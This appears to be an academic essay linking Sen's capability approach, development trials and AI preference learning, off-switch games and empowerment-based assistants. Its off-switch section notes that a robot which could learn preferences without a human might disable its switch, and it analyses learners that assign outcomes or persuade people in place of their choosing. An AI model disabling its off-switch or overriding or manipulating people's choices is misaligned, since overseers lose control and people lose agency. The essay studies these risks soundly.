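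The added effect of a condition seems to vary from place to place. Baird and colleagues cite studies of Mexico and Ecuador, where some households wrongly believed that their payments did not depend on schooling, and enrolled fewer children than households that knew about the condition. A simulation of the Mexican programme suggested that unconditional cash would have achieved only 20 per cent of the gain in schooling. By contrast, another researcher in Mexico compared food parcels with cash of equal value and found that families who got cash ate equally nutritious food and had equally healthy children.

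In *Turning a Shove into a Nudge?*, Benhassine, Devoto and colleagues (2015) tested a middle option between conditional and unconditional cash payments in more than 600 communities in Morocco. The government made small payments to fathers of school-aged children in poor rural areas. It labelled the money as support for education but did not require the children to attend school. In other versions, the payment depended on attendance or went to mothers.

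The label alone produced large gains in school participation. Adding a condition made almost no difference, and neither did paying mothers. The researchers also measured what parents thought of education. A commentary by the consultancy Development Pathways (2013) notes that they gave an arithmetic test to one child per household. None of these measures directly covered what options the families had.

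Parents who receive the labelled payment can keep the money even if their child stays at home, as they can with unconditional cash. The payment still has an aim, because the government has told parents what it hopes they will do. The programme made parents more likely to believe that education was worth investing in, and Benhassine and colleagues think this probably explains the results.

Whether that change of mind widened anyone's options depends on what caused it. Parents who had underestimated the value of schooling may have learned something true, and a family that knows what a school is worth can make better use of it. But the parents may simply have taken the government's word for it. Sen's test for policies that change people's values is easier to pass if the parents learned something true. A father who wanted his daughter to have a secure life both before and after the programme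 can approve of her schooling by the same standard at both times, because he has changed only his opinion about how to achieve that life.

The label might also help explain why a condition mattered in Malawi but not in Morocco. Girls who received unconditional cash in Zomba knew that the programme checked other girls' attendance. One of them told an interviewer that the managers cared about the girls with the condition and not about the others. Unconditional cash may have given her almost the opposite message from the one Moroccan fathers received. This is only a guess, since the trials also differed in country, the children's ages and who received the money. To test it, researchers would have to randomise the label and the condition separately in the same district.

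### Bicycles in Bihar

In 2006, the government of Bihar, a poor state in eastern India, began giving bicycles to girls who went on to secondary school. The bicycles addressed a conversion factor, the long or dangerous journey to school, as the bus does in the hypothetical village.

Muralidharan and Prakash (2017), in *Cycling to School*, could not randomise the programme, which covered the whole state. They used a large household survey and a method called triple difference, which compares girls with boys, Bihar with the neighbouring state of Jharkhand, and children young enough to benefit with those who were not. With invented figures, suppose that enrolment in Bihar rises by 13 points for girls and 5 for boys, while in Jharkhand it rises by 6 points for girls and 3 for boys. The estimated effect of the bicycles is then

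(13 − 5) − (6 − 3) = 5 points

Subtracting the boys' increase removes changes that affected all children in Bihar, such as new schools. Subtracting the result for Jharkhand removes changes that helped girls in both states. The method assumes that the gap between boys and girls would otherwise have narrowed equally in the two states. Muralidharan and Prakash tested this assumption with school records from 2002 to 2006. They did not trust these records for estimating the effect because the records overstated enrolment. Another change that helped only girls in Bihar during the period studied could still bias the estimate.

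The bicycle programme increased girls' enrolment in secondary school at the proper age by an estimated 32 per cent and reduced the gap between girls and boys by an estimated 40 per cent. The number of girls who sat the secondary school examination rose by 18 per cent. These increases are proportional, not in percentage points. The examination result matters because a girl who enrolled only to collect the bicycle would have little reason to stay for the examination.

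Muralidharan and Prakash concluded that the bicycles worked by making the journey shorter and safer. If so, many of the girls who used to stay at home had lacked a real opportunity to go to school. A rise in enrolment after a payment for attendance would not support that inference. Muralidharan and Prakash also found the programme much more cost-effective at raising girls' enrolment than comparable conditional cash transfers in South Asia.

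One possible reason is that the girls helped one another. Cycling in groups is safer than cycling alone, so each girl who enrolled may have made it easier for her neighbours to enrol. Muralidharan and Prakash suggest that seeing girls cycle may also have weakened the belief that girls should not leave the village. Giving the girls cash might not have had these effects, even if every family had spent it on a bicycle, because the bicycle might have gone to a brother.

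However, the programme did not aim purely at capability, because a girl had to continue to secondary school to get a bicycle. One who wanted to ride to a tailoring workshop instead was not eligible. In that respect the programme resembled a conditional transfer, though the bicycle also made the condition easier to meet. A girl who received one could also ride it to a market or a friend's house. Enrolment and examination figures leave out those journeys, as well as girls whose disabilities prevented them from cycling.

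### What an unused option is worth

A ministry can learn much from such studies about which design improves which outcome. In a place like Zomba, it should attach a condition to the payments if it cares only about enrolment, and drop the condition if it cares most about reducing marriage and pregnancy while the payments last. If it cares about both, it must decide how much weight to give each.

In Malawi, conditional cash added an estimated 535 terms of enrolment per 1,000 girls over two years, and unconditional cash an estimated 231. But about 67 fewer girls per 1,000 were married by the end with unconditional cash than with conditional cash. Choosing unconditional cash therefore means giving up about 304 terms of enrolment to delay 67 marriages, or about four and a half terms for each. Further trials could make these estimates more precise, but they could not determine whether the trade-off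 is a good one. Sen would put that sort of question to public discussion, and the girls of Zomba would have more to contribute to it than the ministry.

Both sides of that exchange are functionings. Valuing options is harder, because some people never use them. About 40 per cent of the girls who received unconditional cash were out of school a few months after the programme ended. Enrolment figures do not show which of these girls could have stayed in school, so interviewers would have to ask each girl what she would have had to give up to stay.

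Even if a girl could have stayed, knew it, and left for reasons of her own, the opportunity may have done some good. It may have strengthened her position in an argument with her parents, given her something to fall back on if her work went badly, or encouraged a younger sister. Researchers could measure these effects if they looked for them.

Sen also claims that losing options one would not have chosen can be a loss in itself. No trial can test this, because the two lives he compares, one with those options and one without, contain exactly the same actions. Researchers could ask girls how much money they would accept to give up a school place they did not expect to use. The answers would show how much the girls valued the place, but a girl who had long ago stopped thinking of school as meant for her might accept very little.

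## When a preference learner should open an option rather than pick an outcome

A researcher who finds a woman at home cannot tell from that alone whether she had anywhere else to go. A preference learner has the same difficulty. It is an AI system that estimates what a person wants from her choices or statements and acts on the estimate. Usually it estimates a reward function, which represents her goals numerically. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this approach dominates both the theory and the practice of making AI systems serve human purposes. The usual standard for serving one person is to satisfy her preferences as far as possible.

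That standard leaves open whether the system should bring about the outcome it estimates is best for her, or widen her options and let her choose. Suppose Esha works at home, which is worth 1 to her. A job in town would be worth either 2 or 0, depending on things nobody has observed, such as how much she would enjoy having company. No bus runs to the town, so she has never been able to take the job. Her district uses a preference learner to plan transport and place people in work. The learner can leave Esha as she is, open the option by running a bus, or assign her the job.

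### What staying at home reveals

Designers often model people as noisily rational, which means that they usually choose what is better for them but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. The probability that a person chooses x from a set of options C is then

P(x) = exp(β·u(x)) / Σ exp(β·u(y)), summing over every y in C

where u is the value of an option to her and β is how reliably she chooses. Let β be 1. If Esha could take the job and it was worth 2, she would still stay at home on any given day with probability e/(e + e²), or about 0.27. If the job was worth 0, she would stay with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73.

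Suppose the learner starts by estimating a 50 per cent chance that the job would be better for her, and wrongly assumes that she could take it. One day at home lowers the estimate to 27 per cent. Ten days lower it to about one in 22,000. But there was no bus, so she would have stayed at home however good the job was, and the estimate should still be 50 per cent even after ten years at home.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never noticed the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging. The paper also simulates robots that infer a person's goals from her routes across a grid containing lava, and varies which routes the robot wrongly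 includes or leaves out. It measures the harm as regret, the loss from acting on the mistaken inference instead of the correct one.

When the robot wrongly assumed the person had extra routes but she already had the best one, average regret was about zero (−0.04). When one of the extra routes was better than any she really had, it was 0.23. In Esha's terms, the false assumption does little harm if she would have stayed at home anyway, and more if she would have gone. With 24 trials of each kind and widely varying results, the difference between these averages is only suggestive. When the robot also left out routes the person did have, average regret rose to 2.06, mainly because of a few extreme cases. Her choice could then look like the worst available, and the robot inferred the opposite of her goals.

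Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming many options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This works if the person turned down at least one inferior option, since her choice then cannot look like the worst in the set. But it is bad advice for Esha, who had only one option. If the job is worth 2, home is the worst option in the set the learner assumes, and each day she spends there moves the estimate further from the truth. Freedman and colleagues' other suggestion, that the learner should ask the person what she could have done, suits Esha better.

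A more careful learner could also allow for the possibility that there is no bus. If it starts with a 50 per cent chance that Esha can get to the job, one day at home lowers its estimate that the job is better for her to 42 per cent, but after ten days at home the estimate is back up to 49 per cent. Someone who chose as noisily as the model assumes would probably have gone to town at least once in ten days, so staying home every day suggests that she couldn't go. Without that noise, if Esha always chose what was better for her, the estimate would fall to one third on the first day and stay there, however many more days she stayed home. The learner would do better to find out whether there is a bus.

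### Leaving, opening or assigning

Now suppose the learner knows there is no bus and has to decide what to do. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the job is worth 2, and let r be the chance that Esha, given the choice, picks the better option for her.

- Leaving her as she is yields 1.
- Assigning her the job yields 2p.
- Opening the option yields 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r on average if the job is worth 2, and r if it is worth 0. Weighted by p and 1 − p, that comes to p + r.

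Opening beats leaving if r > 1 − p and beats assigning if r > p, so it is best exactly when r exceeds both. The noise model above gives an r of about 0.73, but 0.8 makes the numbers rounder.

| Learner's estimate p, with r = 0.8 | Leave | Open | Assign | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 | Leave |
| 0.27 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.54 | Open |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.00 | Open |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.75 | 1.90 | Assign |

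Mistaken inference therefore affects what Esha can do as well as what the learner records about her. If the learner wrongly assumed the job was open, p would be 0.27 after one day at home, and the learner would still narrowly favour running a bus. After a second day p would fall to 0.12, and a bus would no longer seem worthwhile. The district would then decide against a bus because Esha stays at home, which she does because there is no bus.

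By the learner's own estimate, opening the option is useful only if r exceeds p, because otherwise no answer Esha could give would change what the learner does. Suppose p is 0.95, the bus runs, and Esha turns the job down. Either the job is worth 2 and she has made a mistake, which has probability 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, or it is worth 0 and she is right, which has probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The learner's estimate of the probability that the job is worth 2 falls only to 0.19/0.23, or about 83 per cent, so it would treat her refusal as an error. Her refusal brings the estimate below one half only if r is greater than p.

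### When she is not the better judge

Adaptive preferences lower r, but only in one direction. If Esha has learned not to want a job, she will reliably stay at home whether or not that is better for her. Let a be the chance that she takes the job when it is better, and suppose that she always stays at home when home is better. Opening then yields 1 + pa. If she is completely resigned, a is zero and opening yields exactly 1, the same as leaving her alone. Assigning yields more than 1 whenever p is above one half, so the learner will compel her to take the job as soon as it estimates that the job is more likely than not to be good for her.

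The value of r also depends on what "better for her" means. Wells (2013), in *Reasoning about Development*, applies Sen's distinction between well-being and agency to Gandhi's 1932 fast, which left him poorly nourished but served a moral aim he put first. A learner that scored only nourishment would count the fast as a series of mistakes, rate Gandhi a poor judge, and so have a reason to feed him. Anyone considering overruling a person because her r is low should first check whether the score leaves out what she was trying to do.

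### The off-switch game

Esha's case has the same structure as a model of whether a machine would let people turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot aims to do what is good for her but is uncertain how good the act would be. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better when the act might be either good or bad, because she will stop it only if it is bad.

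The result changes if she makes mistakes. Let U be the value of the act to her, with switching off worth 0, and suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the act go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the act gets better, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her decisions follow the value of the act. The second is the value that would be lost if her interventions were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it is clear what the car should do and the child is in no position to judge.

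Relative to home, the job is worth +1 to Esha if it is better and −1 if it is worse. Assigning her the job corresponds to acting at once, leaving her at home to switching off, and opening the option to waiting. The advantage of opening is then r minus the larger of p and 1 − p. That larger value is always at least a half, so uncertainty is a reason to leave the choice to her only if she picks correctly more than half the time.

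Later work on the off-switch game supports the general point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot has and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Esha's case shows that uncertainty isn't sufficient, though. With p at 0.7 and r at 0.6, the learner is far from sure but still assigns the job, because 1.4 is more than 1.3.

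A designer could make the learner less certain than the evidence warrants. If it treated p as 0.5 when the evidence supported 0.95, it would run the bus and let Esha decide. Judged by the evidence, that would leave her 0.15 worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. Exaggerated uncertainty made the robot more willing to accept correction but less useful, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

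### How the protection wears off

A learner that starts by opening the option may not keep it open. Suppose the bus runs and Esha can choose afresh each month. The job's worth to her never changes, and each month she has an independent one-in-five chance of choosing wrongly. If she takes the job in the first month, the learner's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and opening and assigning become equally good. If she takes it again in the second month, the estimate rises to 0.94. Assigning the job now yields 1.88 and opening the option yields 1.74, so the learner assigns the job instead of letting her choose. If she instead stays at home for both months, the estimate falls to 0.06 and the learner cancels the bus.

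Either way, Esha loses the choice by choosing consistently. The learner valued her decisions as evidence and no longer needed them once it had enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise a related limit of their model, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. If a robot could find this out another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. The signalling paper leaves repeated interactions for later work.

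A learner that expects change has more reason to leave the decision to her. Suppose there is a chance f each month that the job switches from good to bad for her, or the reverse. Even if the learner was certain last month, its confidence p this month cannot be higher than 1 − f. If f is at least as large as her chance of a mistake, here 0.2, then p never exceeds r, her chance of choosing correctly, and the learner has no reason to take the decision away. This instrumental case for keeping options open resembles the reasoning behind Kreps's rule for ranking sets. It gives people who know their own minds much less protection than it gives people whose lives are unsettled.

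### Giving options a value of their own

Sen thinks that losing the option of a life one would not have chosen can be a loss in itself. A designer could build this into the learner by adding a value v whenever Esha has a real alternative, similar to the k for having an alternative to college. Opening then yields p + r + v. With p at 0.95 and r at 0.8, opening beats assigning if v is more than 0.15. Since p cannot exceed 1, any v above 0.2 keeps opening ahead as long as r stays at 0.8. If resignation brought r down to 0.3, v would have to be above 0.7 for opening to beat assigning when the learner is certain.

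The required weight also grows with the stakes. If the job could be worth 11 or −9, making the stakes ten times as large, v would have to exceed 1.5 to outweigh the same estimates. Some people would welcome this, since it lets officials overrule a choice only when a great deal is at stake. But whoever sets v has to decide in advance how much expected benefit a person's freedom is worth.

A low p creates another problem. A learner with v at 0.25 would run the bus even if the job had a 95 per cent chance of being worth nothing to her, because 0.85 + 0.25 is more than 1. It would add a bad option even though it expected her to be worse off by every measure except the number of things she could do. To avoid this, v would have to depend on which options are worth having, and the learner would need one of the ranking rules that economists and philosophers dispute.

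Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, go further and make people's ability to reach possible goals the whole objective. They cite Sen's approach as their inspiration. Their proposed system never estimates what a person actually wants. An earlier version, Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, gives the reason, which is that preferences change and observers cannot identify them uniquely from behaviour. For each goal g that a person might have, the system estimates C(g), the chance that she would attain it if she had it, with a discount for delay. Her power, measured in bits, is

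I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summing over possible goals

where ζ is greater than 1, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. They suggest setting ζ at 2.

Suppose Esha's possible goals are working at home and working in town, and ignore the discount. If the learner leaves her alone or assigns her the job, she can attain only one goal for certain, which gives log₂ 1, or 0 bits. If it opens the option and she does what she intends 80 per cent of the time, she has log₂(2 × 0.8²), or about 0.36 bits. The learner therefore opens the option by running the bus. How long she has been at home makes no difference, because p does not appear in the calculation. Resignation doesn't count against her in the same way either, since the question is what would happen if she wanted the job. Evaluators in the village had to ask the same question about girls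 who stayed away from school.

Leaving out p means that a job Esha would almost certainly hate adds as much to her power as one she would almost certainly love. As a compromise, Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system gradually learn which goals a person is likely to have and give those more weight. That would make its offers more useful but also bring back the risk of learning from choices she never had.

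Their measure does not always favour more options, because people make more mistakes when choosing from a long list. For a noisily rational person choosing among equally distinct outcomes, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With ζ at 2, that is about two options if β is 1, as it was for Esha, and about nineteen if β is 3. The system would also sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, because the order may be a mistake and an irreversible act ends the person's chance to reconsider. In one of their examples, where people give the wrong order a tenth of the time, it would ask once. These results come from simple mathematical models, and the authors call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

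### Forbidding assignment

Another remedy is to remove assignment from the learner's list of actions. The learner would then compare only leaving and opening, and would run the bus whenever r was greater than 1 − p. With p at 0.95, Esha keeps her choice at an expected loss of 0.15, without anyone having to assign freedom a numerical value.

The rule has to cover more than direct orders. A learner that may not assign the job might run the bus but also cancel the deliveries that make working at home possible, or it might persuade her to take the job. If it could get her to choose the job every time, opening the option would yield 2p, the same as assigning the job, and with p at 0.95 that is more than she would get by deciding unaided. The rule would then forbid assignment without preventing the same result. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying expressed preferences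 cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) applies the capability approach's insight to AI. An assistant might carry out a person's stated objective while gradually reducing her ability to revise it, and satisfying a preference that the system induced does not amount to flourishing. Sen worried that hardship had shaped the preferences of contented poor people, whereas an AI system may itself have produced the preferences it measures.

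A ban on persuasion would go too far, however, because telling Esha the truth about the wages also influences her. The relevant difference is whether the influence makes her choice depend more on what is good for her. Accurate information should make her more likely to take a good job and to refuse a bad one, whereas flattery or pressure makes her more likely to take either.

### Exceptions on a list

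An absolute ban on choosing for people would mean leaving a toddler in control of a car. Nussbaum's approach suggests forbidding such choices except in listed cases. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, offer conditions that could serve as a model. They adapt Sen's notation to AI, replacing his function v, which gave each life a single number, with one that gives a separate score for each thing the person cares about.

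That change protects Esha better than uncertainty does. Suppose home scores 1 for income and 3 for family life, while the job scores 3 for income and 1 for family life. London and Heidari hold that an interaction is permissible only if, for each of the best lives previously open to her, some life at least as good on every score remains open afterwards. Assigning the job fails this test because it is worse for her family life, however sure the learner is about all the scores. The learner could say that the job was better only after adding the scores together, and they leave that weighing to her. (They also require that an interaction leave her at least one life that meets all the thresholds for central capabilities.)

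If the job was better in every respect, assigning it would pass this test, and London and Heidari would then ask whether the paternalism was justified. They give the example of a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong train, and a friend who pulls him off. The friend knows where the man wants to go, the man doesn't know a fact that would change his choice, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is a small burden compared with missing his trip. All four conditions have to hold, and London and Heidari think such cases are probably rare.

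Esha's case does not qualify, because the learner has time to tell her whatever it knows about the job. Telling her might also remove the reason for overruling her. If the information raised r from 0.8 to 0.96, opening would yield 1.91 and assigning 1.90, even with p at 0.95. A month's trial in the job might have the same effect. Heitzig and Potham (2025) let people's reliability vary with their circumstances, which gives the system an incentive to put them in circumstances where they choose better.

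Esha is harder to help if she is resigned. The four conditions refer to what she would choose given her own goals and values, and if those have adapted too, she may choose to stay at home. The conditions would then protect her from compulsion without improving her situation. A district that adopted them would accept some losses of this kind to prevent confident officials or software from deciding whose values are genuine.

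Someone also has to write the list. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks but does not settle when an AI system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing. London and Heidari do not intend their conditions to be applied automatically, and they expect anyone who tries to face serious ethical and technical obstacles. "Knowing what she would choose" is a demanding standard, and a learner that counted an estimate of 0.95 as knowledge would treat the standard as met far too often.

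### Looking further ahead

So far, what Esha does this month has not affected what she can do later. But whether she went to school at ten affects what she can do as an adult. At that age, helping at home was worth 1 to her, and school would have been worth only 0.8, because she disliked it. As an adult without schooling, she can only work at home, which is worth 1. With schooling, she can choose between home and a job in town, which is worth p + r, or 1.3 when p is 0.5 and r is 0.8.

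A learner that counts only the girl's childhood leaves her at home. One that counts childhood and adult life equally gets 2 if she stays at home and 0.8 + 1.3 = 2.1 if she goes to school, so it favours school. If it multiplies the value of adult life by a discount factor δ, school is better when 0.3δ > 0.2, or δ > 2/3. Adult life is longer than childhood, and if it counts as four periods without discounting, school adds 1.2 to the value of her adult life, which outweighs a good deal of unhappiness at school.

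This explains why a learner might offer school, but the same reasoning may also lead it to require school. Suppose a ten-year-old who is free to choose would attend with probability one half. Offering school then yields 2.05 in the two-period case, and requiring it yields 2.1. The case for requiring school rests only on choices she will later make for herself, so it captures Nussbaum's argument from preparation.

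Valuing options for their own sake can tip the balance back towards offering school, but only if the learner looks a short way ahead. If it adds v for each period in which she has a choice, offering yields 2.05 + 1.5v, because she has a choice in childhood for certain and in adulthood half the time. Requiring school yields 2.1 + v, so offering is better if v is above 0.1. But if adulthood counts as four periods and v is 0.2, requiring school yields 6.8 and offering it yields 6.1. Over this longer horizon, a higher v strengthens the case for requiring school, because school ensures that she has a choice in every adult period.

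This arithmetic does not take her age into account. If Esha is thirty and evening classes would open up better jobs for the next thirty years, a learner with a long horizon and a low estimate of her judgement will conclude that it should make her attend. Heitzig and Potham similarly expect, without a formal proof, that a system with their objective would withhold the means of self-harm from someone likely to use them, because her power now counts for less than the power she would lose later. A discount parameter controls how much her later power counts, so whoever sets it also decides how paternalist the system will be, although this looks like a technical choice about time.

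London and Heidari's conditions do not cover this problem, since they apply to competent adults at a single time and leave out how present actions affect later capabilities. A designer could add a restriction like Nussbaum's. The preference learner may require something of children for the sake of their future options, but with competent adults it may consider future options only when deciding what to offer. It would then run the evening classes, tell Esha what they lead to, and keep a place for her if she says no.

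## Artificial agents trained to increase people's options

The more confident a preference learner becomes about what Esha wants, the less reason it has to leave her a choice. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by training AI systems to widen people's options without estimating what they want. Most of these systems use a measure called empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a person's actions could carry about her later situation.

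### Empowerment in bits

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it for a person in state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), over all the ways she might choose her actions

Here A is a sequence of her actions, S′ is the state that follows, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about where she ends up:

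I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If her actions fully determine what happens, the last term is zero. Her empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states she can reach, because the uncertainty about S′ is greatest when she is equally likely to go to each of them. Someone who can reach four states with certainty has 2 bits of empowerment, and someone who can reach eight has 3.

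Empowerment is lower when chance affects the results of a person's actions. If a girl's school bus runs three days in five, she reaches school with probability 0.6 when she sets out and otherwise ends up back at home. Her empowerment is about 0.41 bits, compared with 1 bit if the bus ran every day. Empowerment therefore reflects what Robeyns calls the robustness of a capability.

Empowerment also avoids a fault in simply counting options, which would include ones that a person can't use or that duplicate others. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls several doors. One door is too small for the person to get through, which would be a conversion factor in Sen's terms, so opening it adds nothing to her empowerment. Two others lead to the same place, so opening both adds no more than opening one. By the same reasoning, a second bus to the same school would not count as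 a new option unless it made the journey more reliable.

But when outcomes are certain, empowerment still ranks people by the number of states they can reach, so Sen's objection to Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule applies to it too. Divya has 1.58 bits of empowerment if she can choose only among the brick kiln, domestic service and picking waste, and 1 bit if she can choose between nursing and tailoring.

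### Help without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues trained an assistant on the theory that a person with more control over her surroundings can more easily reach whatever goal she has. Its reward was

R = R₀ + c·E

where R₀ covers general aims such as avoiding collisions, E is the person's empowerment, and c is a weight.

In the first test, a simulated person on a grid tried to walk to a goal square, but heavy blocks trapped her and only the assistant could move them. The assistant could see her and the blocks, but not the goal. A rival method, goal inference, kept a list of candidate goals and updated its estimates as she moved. Each method had 100 trials with randomly placed goals. A trial failed if she had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps.

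| Method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35 steps) | 100% (2.57 steps) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51 steps) | 55% (3.30 steps) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35 steps) | 50% (2.27 steps) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24 steps) | 100% (4.80 steps) |

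*Success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials.*

Goal inference was the better method when it had a short list of goals that included the true one. It failed when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The person then stopped beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about where she wanted to go. Esha gives a preference learner just as little evidence about where she wants to go when she stays at home because there is no bus. The empowerment method avoided this failure because blocking squares around the person reduces the number of places she can go.

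Twenty volunteers then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot could override the player's controls. Its reward depended on landing between the flags, but it could not see them. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so Du and colleagues estimated it roughly from how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's reward included this estimate, and 17 per cent of the time when it did not. They also reported more control when it was included, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions asked.

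The reward included landings in both conditions, so the study shows that a bonus for control can help with a known kind of task, but not that control could replace the task as the aim. When c was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, which Du and colleagues attribute to prioritizing stability too much. A hovering lander keeps its options open but never does what the player wants. This is an extreme case of Nussbaum's point that capabilities would be idle if nobody used them.

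### Measuring the options that people use

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed the measure so that they could estimate it in more complicated settings. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between a person's action and her later state, given how she actually behaves. Du and colleagues had used the maximum of this mutual information over all the ways she might behave.

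Myers and colleagues train two predictors to estimate how much a person's action influences the state she later reaches. Both are trained to pick out that state from a batch of others, but only one receives her action as input. If including the action makes the right state much easier to pick out, her action had a large influence, and the assistant receives a larger reward.

With two blocks on the grid, the new method and the older empowerment method ended with similar results. When more blocks made the task harder, the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant works with a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, their method scored 91, a random assistant 69, a method that inferred the cook's goals 39, and the older empowerment method 5. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their method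 scored 8.4 and the others about 6. The researchers did not test their method with real people.

Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because the assistant only has to learn from what people do. But it leaves out unused options, and empowerment resembled capability because it counted them. For example, a girl might be able to go to school or stay at home, and always end up where she chooses to be. If she goes to school half the time, her effective empowerment on a given morning is 1 bit. If she goes one day in twenty, it is 0.29 bits. If she always goes or never goes, it is zero, as it would be if there were no school.

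Like Kreps's rule, this measure records no loss if the law takes the vote from an Amish woman who never uses it. An assistant that pooled the behaviour of many people would assign some value to an option as long as a few of them used it, but it would still assign none to a school that every girl in the village had given up on.

Myers and colleagues justify the measure with a theorem. Let E be a person's effective empowerment, and let J be the reward she receives on average across all the goals she might have. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

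J ≥ (e/β)·√E

where e is about 2.72 and β is how reliably she chooses. If β is 2, an E of 0.04 guarantees that J is at least 0.27, and an E of 0.16 guarantees at least 0.54, on a scale where J cannot exceed 1. Raising empowerment therefore raises the minimum reward she can expect. Her actual reward may already be above that minimum, so the theorem does not show that every increase in empowerment makes her better off.

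The theorem assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that the person is noisily rational, that her possible goals are spread evenly over the states of the world, and that she can eventually reach any state. Adaptive preferences break a different assumption depending on what "reward" means. If it means what is good for Esha, and she has learned not to want a job that would be good for her, then she is not noisily rational, because she is no more likely to take the job for its being better. If it means what she now wants, she may be choosing well, but the goals of people in her position are concentrated on the few kinds of life that have seemed possible, so they are not evenly spread.

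Myers and colleagues say the argument can hold for other distributions of goals if the designer adds a correction favouring the more likely states. For resigned people, that correction would favour the lives they have come to expect.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a large block of code based on a wrong assumption, which the programmer accepts and then has to repair. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop when there was a decision to make.

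Ellis and colleagues reason that someone typing predictable text has little effective empowerment, because her typing reveals little about the rest of the program. The assistant can write that text for her. To teach it where to stop, they use a language model to estimate how likely each stretch of a program is, and train the assistant to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, each given what comes before it. The first three together have a probability of 0.90, and all four have 0.54. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant would learn to write three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

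In tests on 554 programming problems, another language model simulated the programmer. Training with this method raised the success rate by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline that used a cruder rule for where to stop.

Eighteen people then tried the assistant and an ordinary model with a limit on the length of its suggestions, without knowing which was which. Seventy-eight per cent said they would rather use the new assistant. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other model's. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the other model, and people deleted less of the text they had accepted from it.

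These results show that people liked and used the assistant more, not that they could solve more problems. All the problems came from competitive programming, and the programs used for training were attempts by a language model rather than by people. The human study also used a much looser threshold than the simulation, about 0.06 compared with 0.8.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could automatically take actions that a person would predictably take herself. Unlike predictable code, which is often unimportant, a predictable choice in someone's life may matter a great deal. If Esha has turned down every job in town so far, an assistant could predict that she will turn down the next one. If it refused the job for her, she would lose a chance to reconsider.

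### Whether a person can use an option

These measures differ in how they treat options that a person doesn't know about. If a bus starts running but nobody tells Esha, her empowerment in the original sense goes up, because she could walk to the stop and get on. Her effective empowerment doesn't change until she takes the bus. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power comes closer to the idea of a real opportunity, because it depends on whether she would get to town if she wanted to. She wouldn't if she didn't know about the bus, so a system that maximises her power can increase it by telling her.

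The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's work also assumes that a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses more or less rationally. Suppose habit keeps Esha at home nine times in ten even when she wants to go to town, and she does what she intends the rest of the time. She can then be sure of working at home but has only a 0.1 chance of working in town. With ζ at 2, her power is log₂(1² + 0.1²), or about 0.01 bits, compared with 1 bit if habit had no effect.

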